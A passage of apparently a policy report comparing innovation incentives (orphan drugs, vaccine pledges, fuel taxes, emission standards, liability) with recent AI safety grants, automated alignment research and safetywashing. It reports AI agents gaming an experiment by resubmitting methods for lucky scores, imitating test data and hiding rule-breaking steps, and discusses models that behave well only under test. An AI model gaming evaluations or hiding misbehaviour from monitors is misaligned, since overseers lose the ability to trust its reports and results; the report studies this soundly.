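### Drugs for rare diseases

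The Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which Arbel uses as a model for AI, combines push and pull funding. It originally gave companies a tax credit for half the cost of clinical trials on rare diseases, and Congress later cut the credit to a quarter. It also gives a company seven years in which no competitor can sell the same drug for the same disease. This exclusivity is pull funding because a company gets it only if the drug is approved.

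Companies brought fewer than ten drugs for rare diseases to market in the decade before the Act and have brought hundreds since. Biotechnology also improved enormously over the same period, so the increase can't all be due to the Act. In *Market Incentives and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2008), Wesley Yin tried to isolate the Act's effect by tracking new clinical trials for a large set of rare diseases. The Act led to a significant and lasting increase in trials for the more common of these diseases, but the increase for the rarest didn't last.

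A discount on research is worth little if hardly anyone will buy the result. A tax credit could get companies to work on a safety technique that customers want, such as one that stops a model from inventing facts, much as it could for a drug that treats one of the more common rare diseases. It probably won't be enough for a technique that protects only people who aren't customers, which is like a drug for a disease with 50 patients. Exclusive rights won't help either if nobody wants to buy the technique, and in AI safety they would also be harmful, because the public wants every developer to use a good technique.

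Yin later found that some companies responded to the Act by developing drugs for rare subdivisions of common diseases. Some of this work was useful, since patients with the same diagnosis can need different treatments. But it shows that companies will look for the easiest way to fit even a precise definition, such as a disease with fewer than 200,000 American patients, and no definition of AI safety research is nearly that precise.

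### A promise to buy vaccines

In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to buy a vaccine against pneumococcal disease, which was killing hundreds of thousands of young children a year, mostly in poor countries. Manufacturers would get $7 a dose at first if they agreed to keep supplying the vaccine afterward for no more than $3.50. GlaxoSmithKline and Pfizer were the first to sign up, in 2010.

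The economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reviewed the scheme in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020). By then, companies had developed three vaccines and more than 150 million children had received one, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. Kremer helped develop the idea of such commitments, so he isn't a neutral judge, but few people dispute that the vaccines did a great deal of good.

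People dispute whether the promise produced any new vaccines. The first two were already in late-stage trials when donors made it, and their makers could already expect large sales in rich countries. Critics argued that the donors were paying big companies for products they would have made anyway. Kremer and his co-authors accept that the vaccines were close to completion, but answer that the aim for a technology at that stage is to persuade companies to build enough factories. They point out that poor countries caught up with worldwide use of this vaccine about five years faster than they did with the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such promise. That comparison involves only two vaccines, and they differ in other ways.

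The third vaccine is better evidence that the pledge affected development. The Serum Institute of India made it specifically for poorer countries, and the World Health Organization approved it at the end of 2019, about 12 years after the pledge. But it was a cheaper version of a vaccine that already worked.

For AI, the vaccine scheme is mostly evidence about adoption. A government could promise to buy AI agents that passed a test for data leaks, which might persuade companies to finish a nearly ready method and offer it widely. Offering $1.5 billion for "an aligned superintelligence" wouldn't be much use. The vaccine donors could specify which strains of bacteria the vaccine had to protect against, and regulators had decades of experience in checking whether vaccines work. Nobody could write an equally clear specification for a superintelligence or check whether a company had met it.

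### What fuel and carbon prices did

The theory of directed technical change predicts that making a dirty technology more expensive turns inventors towards a clean one. Philippe Aghion, Antoine Dechezleprêtre and three co-authors tested this on the car industry in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016). They sorted patents from 80 countries into clean (electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars) and dirty (petrol and diesel engines). Fuel taxes differ greatly between countries, and carmakers sell in different places, so some carmakers had more reason than others to worry about fuel prices.

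When companies faced 10 percent higher fuel prices, they filed roughly 10 percent more clean patents and fewer dirty ones. They also tended to keep inventing the same kinds of technology as before, as the theory assumes. For example, a company with a long history of petrol engines was more likely to patent another improvement to them.

The European Union's carbon market had a smaller effect. Since 2005 it has made power stations and large factories hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Smaller plants are exempt, which allowed Raphael Calel and Dechezleprêtre to compare similar companies inside and outside the scheme in *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (2016). The scheme increased low-carbon patenting by as much as 10 percent among the companies it covered, without reducing their other inventions. But those companies accounted for only a small share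 of Europe's low-carbon patents, and other companies did not seem to respond, so the total rose by only about 1 percent.

Permits were often cheap in those early years, and at one point almost worthless, so the result is partly evidence that a weak penalty has little effect. It also suggests that it matters who is charged. If university teams and small firms produce many of the best ideas in AI safety, a charge on frontier developers will reach those teams and firms only if the developers start paying for their work.

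Under both penalties, people could also easily see the price and tell what counted as an improvement, which would be harder under a tax on AI risk. Drivers can read the price of petrol on a sign, and engineers can measure whether an engine burns less of it. An AI model, however, could appear safer than it is.

### Forcing carmakers to clean up

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required new cars to emit 90 percent less carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel by 1975, and 90 percent less nitrogen oxide by 1976. Carmakers said they couldn't do it. In the 1950s, inventors had patented catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases, but nobody had one that would last for years in an ordinary car, and the lead in petrol ruined them.

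Most new American cars had a catalytic converter by 1975. In *Forcing Technological Change* (2010), Jaegul Lee, Francisco Veloso and colleagues looked at patents from the following decades and found that stricter standards led to more invention. Much of it came from parts suppliers such as Corning, which made the ceramic honeycomb that holds the catalyst. This is the opposite of what happened under the carbon market, probably because every carmaker suddenly needed the same part and a supplier could see how many it would sell.

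The government postponed the law's deadlines several times. New cars didn't meet the original limits for carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel until the early 1980s, or the limit for nitrogen oxides until the mid-1990s. Still, the companies made most of the reductions faster than they had said was possible, which is a reason for regulators not to rely on an industry's own claims about what it can invent.

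Four things made this easier than forcing progress on AI safety. The basic chemistry was known, inspectors could measure emissions in grams per mile, the industry had thousands of engineers with the right skills, and a delay of a few years meant dirtier air but not a catastrophe. AI security comes closest to meeting these conditions. Engineers broadly know how to protect a company's models from theft, testers can try to break in, and the developers are rich enough to hire experts. But the basic science of controlling a system smarter than its makers is unknown, and inspectors have no way to measure success at it.

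Even a physical measurement can mislead a regulator. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that detected an official emissions test and fully cleaned the exhaust only during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxide. University researchers had exposed the discrepancy by measuring emissions while driving the cars. An AI model that behaves well only when it detects a test would cause the same problem, even if no engineer had planned it, and a regulator would need some equivalent of the road test.

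### When liability encourages invention and when it stops it

Liability can lead companies to invent safer products or to leave the market. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found signs of both in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), which compared American manufacturers facing different liability costs. At low and moderate costs, higher liability went with more product research. For the average company, it increased research as a share of sales by 15 percent. At very high costs, higher liability went with less research. Companies in risky industries differ from others in many ways, so this evidence is weaker than a comparison of companies just above and just below a cut-off.

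In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied US states that limited how much patients could win in lawsuits against doctors and hospitals. The limits significantly reduced patenting of medical devices, especially in the fields where patients sued most often. The threat of being sued had apparently made doctors willing to buy safer equipment. A penalty on companies that use AI could create customers for safety tools in the same way.

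Their study of medical implants found the opposite. Around 1990, a small firm that made faulty jaw implants went bankrupt, and patients sued the large chemical companies that had supplied the plastic. The suppliers earned very little from implants, so several stopped selling to implant makers. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Galasso and Luo estimate that patenting of implants fell by about a third relative to patenting of other medical devices. In 1998 Congress passed a law that protected the suppliers from most such lawsuits.

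A badly aimed AI liability law could do similar damage. If a court could hold a developer responsible for anything an outside researcher did with its model, the developer's safest choice would be to stop giving researchers access, since it earns almost nothing from their work. Weil's proposals avoid the worst of this problem by targeting the company whose system causes the harm, but legislators would need to protect people who only supply tools or test models.

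Bad publicity can have some of the same effect as liability. In late 2009, news that CT scanners had given hospital patients too much radiation made people more worried about the machines. Galasso and Luo found that manufacturers then developed more technology to reduce the dose. Customers feared a particular failure, and engineers knew how to measure it. The Hugging Face attack might lead to better containment of AI agents for the same reason, but it gives developers less reason to work on failures that haven't happened yet.

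### Comparing the tools

Percentages are a poor way to rank these policies. A 250 percent increase at a firm with two patents adds five patents, while a 10 percent increase at a firm with 200 adds 20. The studies also don't test a grant and a penalty on the same problem, but they can help show the conditions in which each has worked.

| Case | How far off was the technology? | Could anyone measure success? | Did the firms have the skills? | How long did it take? |
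|---|---|---|---|---|
| US energy grants | At the prototype stage | Partly, by testing a prototype | Yes, but they lacked money | Most of the effect on investment within two years |
| NIH grants | Often decades from a drug | Not in advance | Universities made discoveries that companies developed | Often more than ten years |
| British tax relief | Companies chose | The companies judged for themselves | Yes, but many lacked money | Effects lasted up to seven years |
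| Orphan Drug Act | Varied by disease | Yes, in clinical trials | Yes | Years of trials for each drug |
| Vaccine commitment | In late-stage trials | Yes | Yes for the first two companies | Three years to the first agreements, 12 to a new producer |
| Fuel and carbon prices | A mixture of near and distant | Yes, by fuel use or emissions | Yes for carmakers, less so for many carbon-market firms | Within a few years, but small under the carbon market |
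| Car emission standards | Known in principle but not practical | Yes, in grams per mile | Yes, including suppliers | Five years for the converter, over 20 for the last limit |
| Medical liability | Mostly improvements to existing devices | Usually, through injuries | Yes, until suppliers withdrew | A few years |

Penalties worked best when engineers knew roughly what to build and inspectors could check whether they had built it. The vaccine commitment worked under the same conditions. Only the NIH grants regularly paid for research without a clear target, and most of those grants never led to a drug. For AI safety, this favours standards and purchase commitments for problems such as theft, data leaks and AI-generated abuse imagery, and grants for problems such as models with hidden objectives.

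Short timelines complicate this choice because the hardest problems need grants, and grants for distant problems have been the slowest to show results. If companies automate AI research as soon as 2027, as Wiblin thinks they could, hardly any policy in the table would have had time to produce a major invention. The quickest policies were small grants to people who already had an idea and needed money to test it. A penalty can also change what companies do before it takes effect. Carmakers and their suppliers began developing converters once Congress had set the standard, five years before the deadline, so announcing an AI standard early would help even if the fines came later.

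Public research also helped to make the car standards possible. In the early 1950s Arie Haagen-Smit, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology, showed that sunlight turned car exhaust into the smog over Los Angeles. Before that, legislators wouldn't have known which gases to limit. The Clean Air Act followed almost 20 years later, in 1970, and the industry then took only five years to put converters in most new cars. AI safety researchers are probably still working out what to measure, so grants for better tests could do more than a higher fine to make a future penalty effective.

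## What AI safety funding has bought so far

Economists could judge the energy and medical grants because the winners had years to produce patents. Most AI safety grants are too recent to judge this way. Governments, charities and companies have promised several hundred million dollars since 2023, much of it in 2026. It is far easier to find out who got the money than what their research found.

### The Alignment Project

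The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, runs one of the largest programmes for outside researchers. It opened the Alignment Project on July 30, 2025, with just over £15 million, according to AISI's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). By February 2026, new partners had brought the total to £27 million. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60, about one application in 13.

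The grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, and average about £450,000. The programme can also offer researchers cloud computing, credits for using commercial AI models, and advice from the institute's alignment team. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Other contributors include Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, public agencies in Britain, Canada and Australia, and charities such as Schmidt Sciences.

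The winners work on very different things. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in ordinary language that people can inspect. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are modelling how an AI system adapts to its user and what it should remember or forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training algorithm whose results should be easier to predict.

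Ministers promised another round, due to open in summer 2026, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a February 20 press release from DSIT, the parent department of the AI Security Institute (AISI). By August, AISI had posted a notice saying, without giving a reason, that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants.

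Meanwhile, in June, AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and members of its Alignment Team joined researchers from the nonprofit Timaeus to found Resolution, a large alignment research organisation. The Alignment Team had run the Alignment Project, so the move could explain why AISI changed its plans, but this is a guess based only on the timing.

### Other grants and computing programmes

Two American programmes are older. In 2023 the National Science Foundation made the first awards, worth $10.9 million, under its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme for universities. That December OpenAI announced $10 million in Superalignment Fast Grants for outside researchers. It disbanded its Superalignment team five months later.

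Britain has several smaller schemes. AISI's first was a set of 20 grants for studying how AI could disrupt systems such as banking and power supply. In March 2025 it added a Challenge Fund, which Turner's *UK Gov Launches £5M Challenge Fund to Strengthen AI Security* reports is worth £5 million. ARIA, a British agency for high-risk research, runs a programme called Safeguarded AI. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes teams working on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software meets a specification. Formal verification is close to the exploratory work that Trout suspects companies neglect.

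The biggest single grant came from a charity, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which promised Resolution $160 million in July 2026. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires (2026). Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, Transformer's main funder, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. In 2025, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for roughly $40 million of technical safety research.

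Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, made the largest pledge of computing time. CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* reported it on October 14, 2026. In its own announcement, Nvidia promised British researchers $50 million of computing a year for five years. Most of it will go to the wider safety and security community, and the rest to groups at Oxford, University College London and Imperial College. At the time, Nvidia had not yet agreed on the cloud providers, the technical design or the commercial terms.

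| Programme | Date | Size | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | 2023 | $10.9 million in first awards | US universities |
| Superalignment Fast Grants | December 2023 | $10 million | Researchers outside OpenAI |
| AISI Challenge Fund | March 2025 | £5 million | Universities and nonprofits, at £50,000 to £200,000 a project |
| Alignment Project | July 2025 to February 2026 | £27 million | 60 projects |
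| Canada's four projects | February 2026 | $1 million | University researchers |
| Coefficient Giving's grant | July 2026 | $160 million, of which $52 million is conditional | Resolution |
| Nvidia's pledge | October 2026 | $250 million of computing over five years | British researchers |

Adding up the table would give a misleading total. The Canadian projects are part of the Alignment Project, so their money may appear twice. Nvidia set the value of its own donation and will provide it through cloud companies that run its chips. Some money for AI safety also pays for policy work. For example, Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offers roughly $10 million for studying what countries other than the United States and China can do.

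All these sums are tiny compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars a year that technology companies spend on data centres. If the companies spent $500 billion a year, Coefficient Giving's grant would cover less than three hours of that spending, and the whole Alignment Project about 40 minutes. But like Fox's ratio of alignment spending to venture capital, this comparison doesn't measure what researchers would discover with more money. It also leaves out the safety teams inside AI companies, which don't depend on grants, and includes buildings and chips that last for years and mostly serve customers.

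Government budgets can also be a poor measure of what funding has bought. The American testing office that several bills in Congress would expand gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, so money may not be its main problem. Developers and university researchers would learn nothing from additional research that the office didn't publish.

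### From grant to deployed model

The Alignment Project's winners have had less than a year, so AISI has mostly announced what they hope to find. The same is true of the Canadian projects, each of which gets $165,000 for a year, with a possible second year. One deals with failures too rare for ordinary testing to catch. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions once in a million conversations. A tester who tries 100,000 conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of seeing the failure. Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta plans to estimate such risks with statistical methods for rare events (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). A good method would help any regulator that wanted to limit such failures.

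The American grants of 2023 are old enough to have led to papers. To learn whether they made any AI system safer, someone would have to trace each grant to the papers that acknowledge it, then to the developers who used those papers, and finally to a model whose training or testing changed as a result. Outsiders can do most of this with public records, but the last step is much harder because developers rarely publish their full training methods.

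AISI could make that step easier by asking for help from its donors OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, which all build AI models. Each could report once a year which findings from the Alignment Project it had tested and which it had put into a product. The reports would take the companies little effort, and AISI would learn more from them than from a count of papers.

Training on human ratings of a model's answers is one safety technique that certainly reached deployed models. Resolution credits Irving with an important early part in establishing it, but he did that work at OpenAI and DeepMind, so it is stronger evidence about company research than about grants. Companies also had a commercial reason to adopt it, since people prefer a chatbot that does what they ask.

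Nonprofits that work on alignment theory have not had that success. According to Resolution, none has yet changed how developers build the largest models. Resolution's founders wrote this while arguing for a bigger organisation, but they were also admitting a failure of their own nonprofit, Timaeus.

Donations have had a clearer effect on testing. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy has supported, helped build two public tests, HarmBench for jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) and MASK for dishonesty. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) names both as examples of tests that make such failures measurable. Developers can train against a test and regulators can refer to it, though a test doesn't make a model safer by itself. Tests are also easier to share than training methods,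 because a company can use them without changing its product.

### Whether the research would have happened anyway

The AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund asks applicants for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding", according to the institute's *Grants*. That condition is sensible, but it gives applicants an incentive to say their work depends on the grant.

The Canadian awards show why the question is hard to answer. Three of the four project leaders already held Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, which come with research funding. They would have done some research without the new grants, so the grants probably affected what they studied more than how much research they did. Changing what researchers study can still be worth paying for, as it was when energy grants drew scientists towards clean technology.

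AISI is unusually well placed to measure how much research its grants add. It shortlisted 101 proposals, had expert reviewers assess them in depth, and turned down 41. In two years it could compare the projects that narrowly won with those that narrowly lost, as Howell did with energy firms. To do so, it would have to keep its reviewers' scores and track what the rejected applicants did. If most of those who narrowly lost had found money elsewhere and published similar work, the grants would have added little. With so few projects near the cut-off, only a large difference would be distinguishable from chance.

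The grant to Resolution poses a different problem, because Irving and his colleagues were already working on alignment at AISI. The net effect of the $160 million is whatever extra they achieve with more money and freedom, plus the work of people who wouldn't otherwise have entered the field, minus what AISI can no longer do without them.

### Money, people and access to models

Money was at least one of the limits on the Alignment Project's first round. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains that the company's grant would fund more projects that had already passed review. At an average of £450,000 per project, the £5.6 million grant would cover about 12. Funding the 41 rejected proposals on the shortlist would have cost roughly another £18 million, though some presumably did not merit funding.

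AI companies and large nonprofits complain more about a shortage of people. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment progress is "bottlenecked by human researchers", and that they have far more promising directions than people to pursue them. Resolution thinks funders have trouble spending their money because too few experienced researchers are available to start new organisations. It admits it may worsen the shortage. It wants 40 to 80 staff within two years, pays well above what nonprofits and universities usually offer, and doesn't plan to hire people who still need much mentoring.

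These accounts are compatible because hundreds of academics can write a plausible proposal for a one-year project, but few people can lead a laboratory. A new $10 million would probably do more good if spent on a scheme like the Alignment Project, or on training, than on competing to hire the same few leaders.

Outside researchers also need access to the newest models. Resolution expects developers to keep some of their best models from the public for long periods and to share them only with organisations whose security they trust. Governments may also limit what developers can share, as the US government did in June when it made Anthropic withdraw two models. Small groups can't easily afford the security that developers would require, which is one reason Resolution is building a single large organisation. It also wants to share the cost of engineers and get theorists from different fields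 to talk more than twice a year.

The Alignment Project's funding resembles the many small grants that Howell's energy study favours, but small grants won't help a safety project that can't start without a secure building and permission from a developer. Resolution plans to pass on a small part of its grant to outside researchers, which might spread some of the benefit.

AISI took nearly seven months from opening its fund to announcing the winners, because it had to sort through 800 applications, while Coefficient Giving took six weeks from the first conversation to confirming the grant. The difference matters on Wiblin's timetable, but a quick decision about one organisation depends heavily on the funder already being right about its founders.

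### Can AI systems do the research?

If AI systems can do alignment research, the shortage of people matters less. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic and UC Berkeley published a test of this using Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model. They chose ten common failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and leaking private information. For each failure, they asked AI agents to find a way to train a small model to avoid it.

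The agents worked like this:

1. Four agents surveyed the published research on the failure.
2. Five others each picked a promising method and wrote a short paper describing it, before seeing any results.
3. A separate monitor read the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored it on three to five public tests.
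5. All five agents could see the results and try again, for up to 48 hours.

A method's score on each test was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. Training that raised a model from 60 to 90 percent, for example, would score 75 percent. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. A method that scored 80 percent on two tests and zero on a third would therefore score zero overall, although the ordinary average would be 53 percent. Chen and colleagues also excluded methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

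The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their top methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and one method chosen for each failure worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

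#### Why the comparison favours the agents

The agents could try a method, look at the score and improve it, while each person had to submit an idea without testing it, and most first ideas in machine learning don't work. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts on each failure. With that many attempts and a slightly noisy test, the top score is usually partly due to luck. Chen and colleagues point out both problems and don't treat the result as a direct contest.

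Anthropic's summary makes Claude's lead over people look bigger than it was. On deception, it compares the 85 percent of the gap that Claude closed with 20 percent for people, but the 20 percent is an average across six people's proposals. Anthropic also reports that Claude's best method did only 20 percent better than the best human one. That comparison matters more to a funder who could pick the best of six proposals.

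An earlier experiment by Wen and colleagues gave people a fairer chance. Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days improving four of the most promising known methods for training a strong model using only a weaker one's supervision. Agents working on the same problem outperformed them, though two people are a very small sample.

The agents mostly refined what people had already discovered. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods used a single published technique, which trains a model on its own answers that didn't flatter the user. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the human ideas didn't help. Both groups had read the same research literature, so the experiment doesn't show that agents could manage without human ideas, but it may mean that they need no guidance on problems of this kind.

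The monitors found attempts to cheat in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs. Agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score by chance, built training data to imitate the test, or hid a step that broke the rules. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the attempts, because this model's bad intentions usually appear in its written reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of future models.

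#### A production model

The experiment closest to a real product used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. Anthropic asked agents running Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, to make it safer. In 60 hours the agents tried more than 50 solutions. The best one used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released.

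Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its usual procedure. But the usual procedure has to prepare a model for everything customers might do with it, while the agents worked on the same ten failures that the researchers then measured. The researchers also didn't check whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks, which a developer would need to know before relying on the method.

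#### Errors that nobody catches

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automation could make people wrongly confident that a dangerous system is safe. It focuses less on AI systems that sabotage research on purpose than on the mistakes even honest agents will make on tasks where human judgement is poor, such as deciding what a test result implies about a much more capable system. All four wrote the paper at AISI, and two of them, Irving and Jacob Pfau, later helped found Resolution.

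Training makes this worse because developers reward agents for work that human reviewers approve of, so the agents learn to avoid only the errors that reviewers notice. Scientists usually catch the remaining errors by building on a result and seeing whether it fails, but with a powerful enough system, that failure could be catastrophic.

Agents trained the same way may also make the same mistakes. Suppose ten studies each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly declaring a system safe. The chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion if their errors are independent, but still 10 percent if they all rely on the same mistaken assumption. Automation will produce far more than ten papers, and a developer could easily treat their findings as independent when they aren't.

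This argument is consistent with the August experiment. Chen and colleagues cite it themselves and chose problems with clear public tests partly because of it. But it limits what a funder can conclude from their result. Agents can already help with failures that somebody knows how to measure, but the hardest part of alignment is the failures that nobody can measure yet.

### Paying for computing instead of salaries

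An agent in the August experiment cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour. The total saving is proportionally smaller, because five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, and a person paid for eight hours would cost $1,200. The agents tested about 150 methods for that money, compared with one idea for the researcher. Neither total includes the cost of the people who designed the experiment and checked that the tests measured what they were supposed to.

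The chip time was cheap. Training 150 methods for half an hour each takes 75 hours on one chip, or less than $200 if an hour costs $2.50. At that price, Nvidia's $50 million a year would buy 20 million chip-hours, enough to train the models in more than 260,000 such searches. There aren't that many safety problems with good tests. Larger models would use up the hours much faster, but for work like this, a shortage of people who can invent a trustworthy test will limit research long before a shortage of chips does.

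Most of the agents' cost was for using Claude, so a grant that covers only chips could exclude the largest expense. Resolution expects much of its impact to come from automation, which it says will take "lots of tokens". Part of the conditional $52 million in its grant depends on how much computing it turns out to need. That condition is a good idea, because a funder can't yet predict how quickly agents will become useful for theoretical work.

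Some of the money for automated safety research will end up with the frontier developers, since researchers have to pay to use their models. The sums are too small to affect an AI race. Researchers' dependence on the developers is more worrying, because a developer could raise its prices, restrict what outsiders may study, or withdraw a model halfway through a project. A funder could reduce that risk by getting developers to guarantee access for the length of a grant.

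When a failure has a good test, a funder should probably pay for model access and chips, plus a few people to supervise the agents and confirm the results. For other failures, salaries are still the better purchase. Cheaper automated research also makes a new test more valuable, because hundreds of agents can start working on it the day after it is published.

### Research that AI companies pay for

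A researcher who depends on OpenAI's money may hesitate to publish something that embarrasses the company, even without a threat, because their grant will run out and they will hope for another.

OpenAI says that its contribution to the Alignment Project doesn't influence how AISI chooses projects. Renaissance Philanthropy, a charity, helps administer the money, and other donors supply about four-fifths of it. This is much better than a company choosing its own grantees, as OpenAI did with the Fast Grants. But AISI has to ask for donations again whenever it wants a similar fund, and if OpenAI declined, AISI could make about 12 fewer average-sized grants.

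Some advisory board members also have ties to AI developers or grant recipients. DSIT lists Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind; Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who joined OpenAI's board in 2024; and Bengio, whose nonprofit won a grant. These ties aren't evidence of favouritism, since expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals, and a field this small will always have overlaps. AISI could still reassure people by publishing who recused themselves from which decisions.

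OpenAI has a reasonable argument for paying outsiders. It thinks companies are best placed to do research that needs the newest models and a lot of computing, while independent teams can explore ideas that don't fit a company's plans. If today's methods stop working on more capable systems, society will need research that started from different assumptions. The errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues are another reason to fund a variety of teams, because independent groups are less likely to make the same mistake.

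Resolution chose not to join a company for similar reasons. Its founders believe that safety research inside the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, and that anyone who joins with a different plan will get drawn into urgent work on the next model. They also want to be free to speak up, and write that "we might need to yell" if they find only obstacles to alignment.

For now Resolution depends on a single funder. It expects a wave of new donations from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public. Those donors won't necessarily take orders from either company, but they will have more to give when AI companies are worth more. A researcher who concludes that development should stop would be asking them to support an idea that could cost them most of their money.

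Government money doesn't guarantee independence either. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff at the American testing centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could tone down the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others think the connection could bring the centre more influence and money. British researchers with an AISI grant are further from both the White House and the companies, but they too depend on a minister's budget.

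Openness is a better safeguard for research than the identity of its funder. Anthropic employees designed the August experiment, ran it on an Anthropic model and reported a result that helps Anthropic's case for automating alignment. They also published the code and the tests, so others can repeat the work. With a small grant, which would be well spent, a sceptical university team could rerun the experiment, give the human researchers time to revise their ideas, and see how much of the agents' lead remains.

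## Telling safety research from capability research

Governments can reward safety progress, or punish a company for making none, only if someone outside the company can recognize that progress. This is hard because much of the research that makes AI models safer also makes them more useful.

Training on human ratings taught language models to refuse dangerous requests, but it also turned them into assistants that people would pay for. Oversight research looks for ways to supervise a model that is more capable than its supervisors, and a method that finds mistakes in the model's reasoning can also train it to reason better. Robustness research tries to keep a system working in unusual or hostile conditions. A self-driving car that copes with heavy rain is safer, and its maker can also sell it in more cities.

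Tests made for safety research can also end up being used to measure capabilities. GPQA is a set of very difficult science questions, and its creators hoped it would help people study how to get truthful answers from AI systems with greater knowledge than their own. Developers now mostly use it to demonstrate their models' knowledge of science.

### Separating the scores

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely safety tests follow general capability. Their title is their word for presenting progress in capability as progress in safety. They worked in three steps:

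1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put all the tests on the same scale.
2. They calculated the weighted combination of those tests on which the models differed most, a technique called principal component analysis. This combination accounted for 71 percent of the variation, and each model's result on it became its capability score.
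3. They ranked the models by capability and again by each safety test, and measured how well the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 percent means the same order, zero means no relationship, and minus 100 percent means the reverse order.

Pairs of capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent, so a safety test that correlates this strongly with capability tests is hardly different from another capability test. Ren and colleagues called any correlation below 40 percent low.

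| Test | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for oversight experiments | 89 percent |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82 percent |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 81 percent |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 79 percent |
| GPQA | Answering expert questions, for oversight experiments | 78 percent |
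| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33 percent |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −31 percent |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −67 percent |
| Weapons test, biology section | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88 percent |

Scores on about half the safety tests closely tracked capability, so a company could improve them just by training a bigger model. The more capable models did worse on the last three tests in the table, so capability progress alone wouldn't improve those scores.

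Small differences in scoring can determine whether a test measures safety or capability. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 percent of the time when it assigns 70 percent confidence to its answers. One common measure, the Brier score, adds the calibration error to a second term that shrinks as the model gets more answers right. Suppose model A always assigns 60 percent confidence and is right 60 percent of the time. Its calibration error is zero and its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Model B always assigns 95 percent and is right 90 percent of the time, so its Brier score is 0.05² + 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.09. Lower is better, so B scores better even though only A is well calibrated. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, while the calibration error alone had a 20 percent correlation.

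A safety test whose scores correlate weakly with capability isn't necessarily good, since random scores would also correlate weakly. A technique may still be useful even if the test used to measure it correlates strongly with capability. If the technique raises one model's safety score without changing its capability scores, the improvement can't come from using a bigger model. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep to such comparisons voluntarily, because earlier efforts to control for capability faded as a test became popular, but a funder can require the comparison in a grant agreement.

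### Newer models and tests

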